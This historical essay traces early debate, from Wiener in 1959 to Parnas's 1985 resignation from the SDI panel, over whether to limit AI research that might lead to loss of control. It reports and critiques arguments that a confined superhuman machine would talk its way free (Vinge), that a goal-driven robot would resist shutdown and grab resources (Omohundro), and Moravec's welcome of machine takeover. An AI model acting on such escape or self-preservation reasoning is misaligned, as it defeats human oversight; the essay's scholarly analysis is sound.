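# Early expert debate over limiting research that might lead to loss of control of AI

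## What was being debated, and where the worry came from

In February 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a private meeting of computer scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They discussed whether machines might one day escape human control and whether their profession should do anything about it beforehand. The meeting is the best-known episode in a debate, already decades old by then, over whether researchers should refuse, contain or stop some kinds of work on intelligent machines.

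Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct a computer system whose actions matter to them. Some of those who worried about it pictured a machine that acts too fast. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared the problem to driving a car that may hit a wall before the driver can see the danger and stop. Others pictured a system too complex for anyone to predict. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, described in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) how city dwellers might come to depend on computer networks for electricity, traffic, police and banking after those networks had grown too complex for anyone to understand fully. Still others pictured a machine more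 capable than its makers, a possibility that Alan Turing raised in 1951 in a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). Turing thought that even if people could keep such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

These problems need different solutions. Requiring a machine to wait for human approval helps if the problem is speed. It helps much less if the person cannot follow what the machine is doing, and perhaps not at all if the machine can persuade the person to approve.

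The limits that people proposed over the years come in five kinds:

- Personal refusal: a researcher declines to do certain work, as when a programmer turns down a weapons contract.
- A moratorium, meaning an agreed temporary halt to a defined class of experiments. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, that is, DNA spliced together from different organisms.
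- Containment, which allows research only in facilities built to stop its products from getting out. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses behind airlocks works this way.
- Permanent abandonment of a line of inquiry. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed this in 2000 for certain dangerous knowledge and named it relinquishment.
- A behavioural constraint: a condition built into a system that it must not violate whatever its task, such as a robot arm that will not move while a person stands within reach.

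Refusal, moratorium, containment and relinquishment are research limits, because each stops, delays or confines a line of research. A behavioural constraint applies instead to a finished machine, such as a robot arm, and leaves its engineers free to study whatever they like. If anything, it creates more research, since someone has to work out how to state the constraint exactly and how to make sure it holds. Research limits therefore matter mainly to people who think the machine will be too fast, complex or clever for that work to succeed, and who see few other options.

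### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener gave the article as a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May. He argued against the common view that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

His main counterexample was a program for playing checkers (draughts) on IBM computers. A simple game program gives fixed weights to things like pieces won and freedom of movement, scores each possible move and picks the one with the highest score. The learning version stops from time to time, works out from its past games which weights would have fitted best with winning, and then plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs played markedly better than their programmers. He concluded that they had escaped their maker's "completely effective control".

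A man who loses at checkers to his own program can no longer predict its moves, but he can still switch it off, so the loss alone is weak evidence of danger. Wiener's case for danger also relied on the machine's speed. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but if the machine finishes its task first, the understanding comes too late to be of use.

Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia. A patient with the disease may have sound muscles but be unable to stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. A person who has a working off switch but does not know when to press it is in much the same position. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is not clever,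 and Wiener said explicitly that machines can outrun people in this way without surpassing human intelligence. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level of reasoning for a long time.

From this he concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later writers on the subject return to this sentence more than any other. His grimmest example was a learning machine in charge of the nuclear button. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

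Wiener never asked researchers to stop, but he came closest at the end of the article, where he turned from machines to science itself. He observed that an individual scientist sees only a small part of a process that runs over many lifetimes, and he rejected as naive the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. He appealed to scientists' consciences, urging them to try hard to imagine where the full use of their inventions would lead, but he proposed no rule about which experiments to do.

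Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules, and that unless it malfunctions, its output contains only what was put in. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion too.

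Samuel's reply works well against the idea of a machine that rebels, but it does not address the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by doing what its program specifies. By mentioning subsidiary intentions, Samuel conceded most of what Wiener's argument needed, because an intention can follow strictly from a programmer's instructions and still be one the programmer would have vetoed had he seen it in time. Samuel did establish that the instructions are the place to look for the fault. If the fault lies there, the natural remedy is to write better instructions, and there is no obvious reason to limit research.

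Samuel's program had learned to play at the level of a good county player, far above Samuel himself. Michie later judged that this did much to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that you only get out what you put in. Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Some two decades after the exchange, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed, unlike the one from 1960, and wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

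### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Unlike Wiener's machines, which could be stupid, the machine I. J. Good described was by definition cleverer than any person. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing and Michie on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many writers date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

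Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are and could design even better machines. The result would be an intelligence explosion, his term for a self-accelerating series in which machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The early steps are hard to fault because they follow from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. But the explosion also depends on an assumption that the definition does not guarantee, which is that improvements will not become harder to find so quickly that the series slows greatly.

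Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because people who asked the machine how to control it would already need to have it under control, at least enough to trust its answer.

Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage nearly always leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Much of the later alarm therefore rests on an argument by someone who wanted the machine built soon. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a history of what AI researchers of the 1970s thought about their social responsibility, notes that Good mentioned the possibility of the human race becoming redundant, and other ethical problems,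 but devoted most of his paper to ideas about how to build such a machine.

Five years later, Good gave the danger more weight. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) he again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but he now suggested that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He still did not propose holding back research. His timetable proved too optimistic, but his definition of an ultraintelligent machine stayed in use. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, quoted it in 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the essay that made the subject widely known.

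### What computer scientists thought in 1972

Wiener, Samuel and Good were giving their own views, and the only evidence of opinion across the field is a small poll taken in 1972, which Michie reported in *Nature* in February 1973. It covered sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

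The figures are uncertain because Michie did not say how many of the sixty-seven answered that question, or how the sixty-seven were chosen. He also did not define takeover, which could mean anything from a coup by machines to humans gradually losing control of decisions. None of the answers he reported clearly fits the view that the risk is small but real. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a later summary of the poll, notes that he wrote little about the method and says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He probably did, because Powell found in the archives that he had handed out the same questionnaire at a meeting in June 1972.

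Even so, nearly half of the respondents, all of whom worked in or near the field, thought the risk of a takeover was substantial or worse. Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. They did not think the risk was close. On AI Impacts' reading of Michie's graph, roughly a third each expected a machine with the intelligence of an adult human in twenty years, in fifty years and in more than fifty years.

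As far as the published accounts show, nobody asked them whether the risk was a reason to limit research. That question was a background concern at the June meeting, which Michie organised at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. The ten men who took part came mostly from university and industrial laboratories. One of them, Cordell Green of Stanford, listed the risks they discussed in an unpublished outline. Powell quotes one as "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems". This was also Michie's worry about the city networks, and "loss of control" became the lasting name for it.

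They responded to this danger by proposing more research, on programs that could understand other programs, and in November of that year Michie recommended auditing procedures for software. They were willing to consider state control of access to large databases to address a different danger, the use of computers by political megalomaniacs. Powell finds that they largely refused to think about whether their fears should lead to limits on their own research. In the statement they signed at the end, they said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree, and they made no commitments.

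Powell argues that the claim that it was "too early" was disingenuous, and that worry about funding lay behind much of it. A report to the British government by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to draw money away from robotics, Michie's own field. During planning, the word "responsibility" in the meeting's title was also changed to "implications", and a discussion first planned around threats came to include benefits. This evidence is persuasive for Michie, though circumstantial. It fits John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, less well. He also thought it too early to speculate, but his reason was that once AI existed, people would understand the consequences of different policies much better than they did in 1972. One can hold that view honestly. But it is itself a confident forecast, which is at odds with thinking it too early to speculate, and it depends, like Good's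 proviso, on getting sound advice from the machine.

Michie tried to bring the group together again in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money or enough people willing to come.

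## Why some computer scientists thought machines could escape control

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an American physicist who had studied how machines can learn from data for over thirty years, added equations and dates to Good's verbal description of the intelligence explosion. In 1993 Vernor Vinge argued that nobody would be able to ban or confine machines capable of such an explosion. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist in Palo Alto, argued that even a chess-playing robot would have a reason to resist being switched off. One of these arguments could be right and another wrong, because a machine could resist its owner without ever improving itself, and machines could in principle improve very quickly while still doing exactly what people ask.

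### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, dated modern AI from a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, which he called Milestone A. He then listed six milestones still to come:

- B: a general theory of problem solving, covering learning and the invention of new concepts.
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- D: a computer that can read almost any English text and store the contents in a form it can use.
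- E: a machine that solves problems about as well as a person in the fields its designers chose, such as mathematics and science.
- F: a machine with about the capacity of the whole community of computer scientists.
- G: a machine with many times that capacity.

Solomonoff thought the general theory was the main bottleneck and could take 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. Machines that could improve themselves and read might follow within five or ten years, and a human-level machine a few years later. Going from there to the combined ability of the computer science community would mostly take money. Training the first machine would be expensive, but its owners could copy its memory into the next one cheaply. He estimated that computer science had several thousand creative people at most, so ten thousand copies would match them, and he allowed about ten years to build those.

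The runaway growth comes between F and G. Solomonoff assumed that with only human researchers, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years. Adding an equal number of artificial researchers would cut the doubling time to two years. The same money would then buy more artificial researchers, who would make computing cheaper still.

A simplified case shows why this loop differs from ordinary growth. Let C be research capacity, with a starting value C₀. If capacity grows in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC, the growth is exponential: it adds the same percentage every year and never becomes infinite. If more capacity also raises the percentage, so that dC/dt = kC², the solution is C = C₀/(1 − kC₀t). The bottom of that fraction shrinks to zero at t = 1/(kC₀), and C becomes infinite. With kC₀ = 0.25 a year, that takes four years. If capacity brings diminishing returns instead,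 for example dC/dt = k√C, growth is slower than exponential. Starting each case at C₀ = 1 with k = 0.25 gives these values:

| Years | Diminishing returns (k√C) | Exponential (kC) | Runaway (kC²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 3.9 | 2.21 | 2.65 | 40 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

After a year the columns are almost the same, so someone with only the early figures would struggle to tell which kind of growth was under way.

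In Solomonoff's model, c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers.

dc/dt = Rx

d ln x/dt = Ac

The first equation makes the community grow by the amount of computing that the money buys. The second makes the percentage improvement in computing proportional to the size of the community. He set A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733, which gives the four-year doubling when c stays at 1. Combining the two gives

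dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² has the same effect as in the simplified case, and c becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. R = 1 means spending enough each year, at starting prices, to match the entire human community. Solomonoff published times of 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter times of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. In this model, cutting spending by 99 per cent, from R = 1 to R = 0.01, delays the point at which c becomes infinite by about seventeen years but does not prevent it.

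To put a date on it, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars then and, after forty years of falling prices, 100 million. If spending then continued at ten million dollars a year, he expected to reach his "infinity point" about eleven years later, in the mid-2030s. Most of those eleven years would look uneventful. The community would take more than five years to double in size under his equation. It would reach ten times its original size only about fourteen months before the infinity point, and a hundred times six weeks before it. People might therefore react too late, like Wiener's driver who cannot stop before hitting the wall.

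Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have broken down, and he claimed only that growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely. He also identified the model's weak point as its assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so until then only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He admitted that there was only "a faith based on performance of the past" that technologies not yet discovered would continue the trend.

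Solomonoff's prediction of infinite growth depends on his second equation, in which each researcher adds the same percentage to computing power per dollar, however advanced the technology already is. If each added the same fixed amount instead, so that dx/dt = Ac, and everything else stayed the same, then with R = 0.1 growth would be only exponential. After eleven years the community would be a little less than four times its original size. Nothing in the 1985 paper rules this version out, and the history he relied on may even favour it. Far more people were surely working on computers in 1985 than in the 1950s. If each had added the same percentage, the doubling time should have shrunk over those decades, but Solomonoff used a steady four years.

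After the paper had gone to press, he added an argument on the other side, that returns to size might increase. Two scientists working separately do about twice the work of one, but two who communicate well do far more, and the parts of a single large machine would communicate much better than any two people. He had no working example, though. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had done well in several areas, had not found good rules of thumb for improving itself.

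Solomonoff worried about how a society would absorb a century of advances, from relativity to the hydrogen bomb and the digital computer, in a single year. He did not predict that machines would turn against people. He hoped they would explain each new technology and forecast its effects, and he thought people would be foolish to use a technology that nobody could explain to them. His reasoning assumes that people would still be making the decisions.

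### Vinge on why nothing would hold

Vernor Vinge assumed that smarter-than-human machines would not stay under human control. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He used "singularity" to mean the point after which smarter-than-human minds make the future unpredictable, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

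Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that had it, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. A ban on AI would leave the other routes open. Vinge thought that work on networks and interfaces was the easier way to superhuman intelligence, and that most of the people doing this work did not recognise that it could lead there.

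Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be sudden. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die, while people can test one in their heads thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to run such tests faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. Unlike Solomonoff's equations, this analogy gives no rate that anyone could check. Hanson (1998) sought closer scrutiny of the idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, inviting 34 people to comment, of whom 13 did. In the email debate that followed, someone argued that AI would evolve very quickly because it could pass on what it had learned directly to its successors. Hanson replied that this suggests faster change, other things being equal, and that the real dispute was over how much faster and whether other things were equal.

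Vinge told his commentators that he started from the claims that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would bring kinds of progress that people understand less well than past advances. Neither claim was about control. In his 1993 essay, he had gone much further and predicted that the human era would end soon after superhuman intelligence appeared.

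In the essay, Vinge considered three ways to prevent that and rejected each. He was answering the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who had proposed surrounding such machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their output and use it safely. To argue against physical "confinement", Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that in that time the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

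This argument is weaker than it seems. Extra time to think doesn't give a confined machine more information, and if it has very little data about its operators, it may run out of things to learn about them. Its advice also can't free it unless someone acts on it. Operators take a smaller risk if they ask only for things they can check, such as the proof of a theorem, than if they ask how to run the economy. But they also get less use out of the machine, and a rival who asks for more would have the advantage.

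Vinge also thought that competition would defeat both built-in rules and bans. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would, in his view, make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so people competing with one another would prefer the dangerous kind. He thought that laws against building such machines would fail even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

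Vinge criticised Good for treating the ultraintelligent machine as something people could use, and said that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But if nobody can use the machine, building it first brings no advantage, and a government that believed Vinge would have little reason to race. Bans could still fail, as Vinge expected, because each earlier step, such as a slightly better automated factory or weapon, gives its owner a real advantage, and nobody knows which step is the last. Bans could also fail because governments don't believe Vinge, but the cause would then be ignorance of the danger or disagreement about it, and a government can do something about both. Vinge did not discuss whether countries could agree on a ban and check that the others were keeping it.

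Vinge was the most pessimistic of these writers about control, but he said he was not proposing less money for AI research. He thought people could still influence how the change began. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building artificial minds, but he ended up unsure, because humans evolved through a long history of deadly competition and a machine built from scratch might be gentler.

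If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complicated work of designing it. He also reported disagreement about how much hardware a mind needs. At a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in 1992, a minority thought the largest computers already had at least a thousandth of the human brain's computing power. Most participants expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the brain might be ten billion times as powerful as those computers.

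### Omohundro's chess robot

Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, but he gave no reason why a machine would want to escape. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) took a reason from economics and used it to argue that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. The transcript of his March 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), sets out the argument step by step for a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

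He began by defining an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. The definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. If such a system can change its own software, improving itself serves its goal, because a more efficient algorithm will improve every game it plays from then on. A change that accidentally altered the goal would do lasting damage, judged by the original goal, so the system has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is and to protect it.

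Real systems have several goals that conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers must weigh one against the other. Economists describe such weights with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Omohundro appealed to a theorem, originating in John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, which says that an agent can lose resources for nothing in return unless it acts as if it were maximising its expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In his example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel without ever being better off. Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect its own design would remove such flaws before anyone exploited them, provided the repair did not take too many resources.

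A robot built to play chess will protect its utility function from changes, because a later version with different preferences would work for something else. It will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming whoever had them before. Omohundro said that such a robot would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

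He allowed exceptions to the rule that a system would protect its utility function. The most interesting, which came from Carl Shulman, was that a system might add a preference for revenge and show it to its rivals to deter them.

Omohundro's argument relies on assumptions that do not hold for an ordinary chess program. Such a program searches through positions for a good move. Nothing in the search represents the computer, its power cable or the person about to pull it, so the program cannot choose moves to keep the power on. Someone would have to build Omohundro's robot with a goal that concerns the world and extends past the current game, a model of the world that includes itself and its owner, and some means of acting on the model's predictions. The robot must also expect resistance to succeed. If the owner is likely to notice and scrap it, letting the owner switch it off may lead to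 more chess. Omohundro confined his claim to "sufficiently powerful" systems, and much of the argument depends on that condition.

The theorem contributes less than it seems to, because it requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't restrict what they are for. A robot that ranks obeying its operator above playing chess can be consistent. The chess robot is dangerous because its designers gave it the goal of playing chess and left out everything else they cared about, which is close to what happened in Wiener's bottle factory. Omohundro called the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which is consistent with this, so the dispute is over how hard the drives are to counteract.

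Omohundro thought outside barriers were hopeless because a system denied access to its own code would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. He also considered giving the system something like a revulsion to changing its code, but expected it to build a second agent to do the forbidden work. That is a good objection to an aversion that covers only editing the system's own code, but it does not show that every wording would fail. Omohundro concluded that designers should take great care and build human values into these systems, but he did not call for a limit on research.

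Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, later stated the argument more cautiously, saying that if machines understand the economic principles and wish to act efficiently, they will modify themselves to follow those principles more closely. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the inference that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for many different goals. Many of Omohundro's early listeners rejected the idea outright. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that he had expected people to start discussing safe designs, but some instead stood up in his lectures, red in the face, and shouted. He added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic. It is much harder to say whether a real machine would meet the argument's assumptions than to follow its logic.

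### A welcome successor, or a robot insect

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, cheerfully accepted that people would lose control of machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to equal people within about forty years. He foresaw a world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but said that this was not oblivion (passage reproduced on organism.earth).

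Moravec explained how machines might escape control to the writer Charles Platt, who profiled him for *Wired* in 1995 (Platt, in *Superhumanism*). Robots would first do all the work, in companies programmed to obey the law and pay taxes. Platt asked what would happen if the companies looked for loopholes, and Moravec proposed further rules and policing. When Platt objected that this still seemed unstable, Moravec agreed, and said that writing the laws for these machines would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He then described a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its research robots unsupervised in space. Competition would make them evolve rapidly, and he did not think humanity would last long once they took an interest in the Earth.

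Moravec gave two main reasons for not minding if machines took over. He thought that a disaster such as a large meteor would eventually be too much for human beings as they are now, and that only radically changed descendants could survive it. He also saw the machines as humanity's children, so their taking over would no more be an extinction than one generation replacing another. He thought resistance was useless anyway, and compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". When Platt asked about people who do not love the boulder, Moravec answered that they would get used to it.

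The comparison with children holds only if the machines inherit something worth passing on. Moravec expected them to keep many human values because they would develop from programs that people had written. But he also expected fierce competition in space, which would favour traits that help a machine compete, and kindness to its ancestors may not be one of them. Even someone who accepted his whole forecast could object that the people alive at the time had not agreed to be replaced. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT called Moravec's book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose called some of its ideas "horrific". Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is mostly about what is worth preserving.

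Other critics thought the discussion premature, and some of their best evidence came from Moravec's own laboratory. In 1979, after a decade of work, his robot could reach its destination three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet. In 1995 he told Platt that the best robots could think at "insect level". A robot that a Connecticut company designed to deliver hospital linen fell down a flight of stairs because it missed a stop marker. Moravec also kept pushing back his forecasts. In the 1970s he thought machines might match people by the mid-1980s, around 1978 he added twenty years, and by 1995 he was saying 2040. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, judged that the near-term predictions in *Mind Children* had held up well except for a big one, mobile robots to help around the house, which still did not exist because the early models had not attracted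 customers.

There were also objections in principle. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program, however good, does not amount to understanding anything. Even if he was right, this offers little reassurance, since Wiener's factory ruined its owner without understanding anything. Penrose argued that human thought includes something no computer can carry out. His argument bears more directly on the danger, because if Penrose was right, there may be a limit to what machines can do.

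The gap between linen robots and superhuman minds is weak evidence about whether such minds are possible, but it was a serious obstacle to limiting research. Solomonoff's general theory was still missing in 1990, so nobody could have said which experiments a moratorium should cover. Vinge thought the decisive step might surprise even the people who took it, and imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". If he was right, waiting for a clear warning is unsafe, but acting before one would have meant restricting more or less the whole field.

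## Refusing to do the work: the 1980s

Computer scientists who limited research in the 1980s did so by refusing to do the work themselves. They worried about ordinary computers, rather than superhuman machines, acting automatically in a war, too fast for anyone to step in and in ways that the programmers had not foreseen. Much of their argument drew on *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had become known for ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist.

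### Weizenbaum's two grounds

Weizenbaum thought scientists should leave some research undone. Downes, a Canadian writer on education, quotes his two reasons. Weizenbaum said some proposals, such as connecting an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, ought to disgust any civilised person who contemplates them. He objected to others, such as automatic speech recognition, because they would plainly have side effects that nobody could reverse or entirely foresee.

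Weizenbaum had in mind the Pentagon's research agency, which was paying for the main American work on speech recognition. A lecture slide in the University of St Andrews' *And finally …* lists his objections: the system might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and somebody might use it to monitor telephones. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, April 1976) defends the last objection by citing a news report from the previous August that the National Security Agency was intercepting nearly all the cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorting it by computer. Weizenbaum inferred that the agency left out telephone calls only because no machine could yet recognise speech.

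The second ground rules out too much as a general test, since nobody could have reversed or entirely foreseen the effects of the telephone either. His case against speech recognition depends on what certain organisations would do with it, and a person can object to those uses without objecting to the research. But the same program may be used to transcribe a doctor's dictation and to monitor telephone calls, so someone who wants to prevent the monitoring may have no chance to act once the research is done.

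Objections based on disgust have a different weakness, which is that people who do not share the disgust have no reason to accept them. Weizenbaum acknowledged this, writing that his judgments had "no moral force except on myself".

Weizenbaum's best-developed example was computer psychotherapy. He feared that it would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he compared a program that "cured" people this way to a prefrontal lobotomy, which also removes symptoms while harming the patient. His objections did not depend on computers being stupid. He wrote in the book that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, but he thought that its intelligence would always be alien in some human matters because a computer cannot learn about life by growing up as a person.

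### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy attacked Joseph Weizenbaum's book in a review titled *An Unreasonable Book*. In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) wrote that Weizenbaum's position, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it that way. A later draft traced the book's politics to the new left, which Weizenbaum compared to calling people "commies". In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) conceded that the wording would have to change, but he kept the point because he wanted to defend the Defense Department. He thought that scientists' estrangement from defence had harmed the country and would harm it more. This is a direct objection to refusal, since every scientist who refuses adds to the estrangement.

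McCarthy's other main objection was that once people regard research as obscene, Weizenbaum's word for work that disgusted him, many of them will start asking how to prevent it. He asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity. He believed that the technology assessment movement was already seeking a power of approval over scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it.

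Weizenbaum had not asked for such power. He wrote that people do not need experts to guide them on moral questions, and that even views he considered dangerous "should be discussed, not suppressed". The two men were partly arguing about different things, since Weizenbaum was describing how he decided what to work on, while McCarthy was describing what a committee might do with the same vocabulary. McCarthy's worry is reasonable when a rule binds other people, but it does not apply to a personal refusal.

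McCarthy accepted some kinds of caution. He thought that work on a computer psychotherapist was premature, and he knew of no program he would support. He wanted to debate whether such work was immoral even if the researchers took medicine's usual precautions of testing whether the treatment worked and what side effects it had. He also asked Weizenbaum to clarify what his book said about recombinant DNA, since the biologists had apparently worried only that something infectious might escape from the laboratory. McCarthy could discuss that kind of danger in a way he could not discuss obscenity, because someone can say what would escape and how to stop it.

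Weizenbaum later reduced his position to one rule for computer scientists, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls from a conference working group: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". McCarthy could have accepted this rule, since he had already remarked in his review that computers should not do a task that nobody should do, and Weizenbaum had agreed. The rule does not specify which tasks those are. In the 1980s, plans to automate parts of nuclear war made that question urgent even for people who had never objected to speech recognition.

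### Computers in a nuclear war

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency began Strategic Computing, a programme to develop machine intelligence for military use, including a driverless vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. In March that year President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", in a speech that led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as Star Wars. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), based in Palo Alto, became a leading critic of both programmes. Three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, published a critique of Strategic Computing in 1984.

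In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) cited the Pentagon's own advisers to show how far the laboratories were from what the military wanted. In December 1984, a Defense Science Board task force had compared current demonstrations with what it called "Real World; Life or Death" applications. It estimated that military computing needed to become a billion times more powerful, accounting for both speed and the amount of information to process. Smith likened this to the difference between one day in a hamlet of a hundred people and a century in the New York metropolitan area.

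If such gaps were only a matter of computing power, a supporter of the programme could fairly answthat research is meant to close them. But Smith objected that a faster computer is no better at handling situations its designers did not think of, and war produces many of these.

Borning (1987) judged it quite impossible at the time to keep computers out of nuclear systems, because nuclear strategy allowed such short warning times that only computers could analyse the data and control communications. He added that systems for verifying arms control agreements also depended on computers. Critics therefore had to specify which tasks computers should not perform, and why.

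### Why Parnas resigned

David Parnas gave the most detailed explanation for quitting one such job. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years when, in 1985, he joined a panel advising the SDI organisation on the computing it would need. He resigned on 28 June and attached eight short essays to his resignation, which he then published. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) said that his conclusions did not rest on political or policy judgments and that, unlike many academic critics, he had not objected to defence work in the past. The New York Times (1985) reported that he remained a consultant to the Navy.

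Parnas first explained why software is less reliable than a bridge or an amplifier. Continuous mathematics describes bridges and amplifiers, so a small change in input causes a small change in output, and engineers can rule out surprises by keeping every part within its normal range. A program moves between separate states, and changing a single digit can put it in a completely different one. Engineers can test every state if there are few of them, but a program with 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a billion combinations. A machine running a thousand tests a second could check them all in 12 days. With 60 conditions, it would take more than 36 million years. Software also lacks the repetition of computer hardware, which consists mostly of copies of a few small circuits, so engineers can test each kind exhaustively.

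Programmers cope by trial and error. According to Parnas, companies release a program once new errors are being found slowly enough for managers to accept, and users then find more. Military software was also corrected in the field. He described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to make corrections, and he said there were debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

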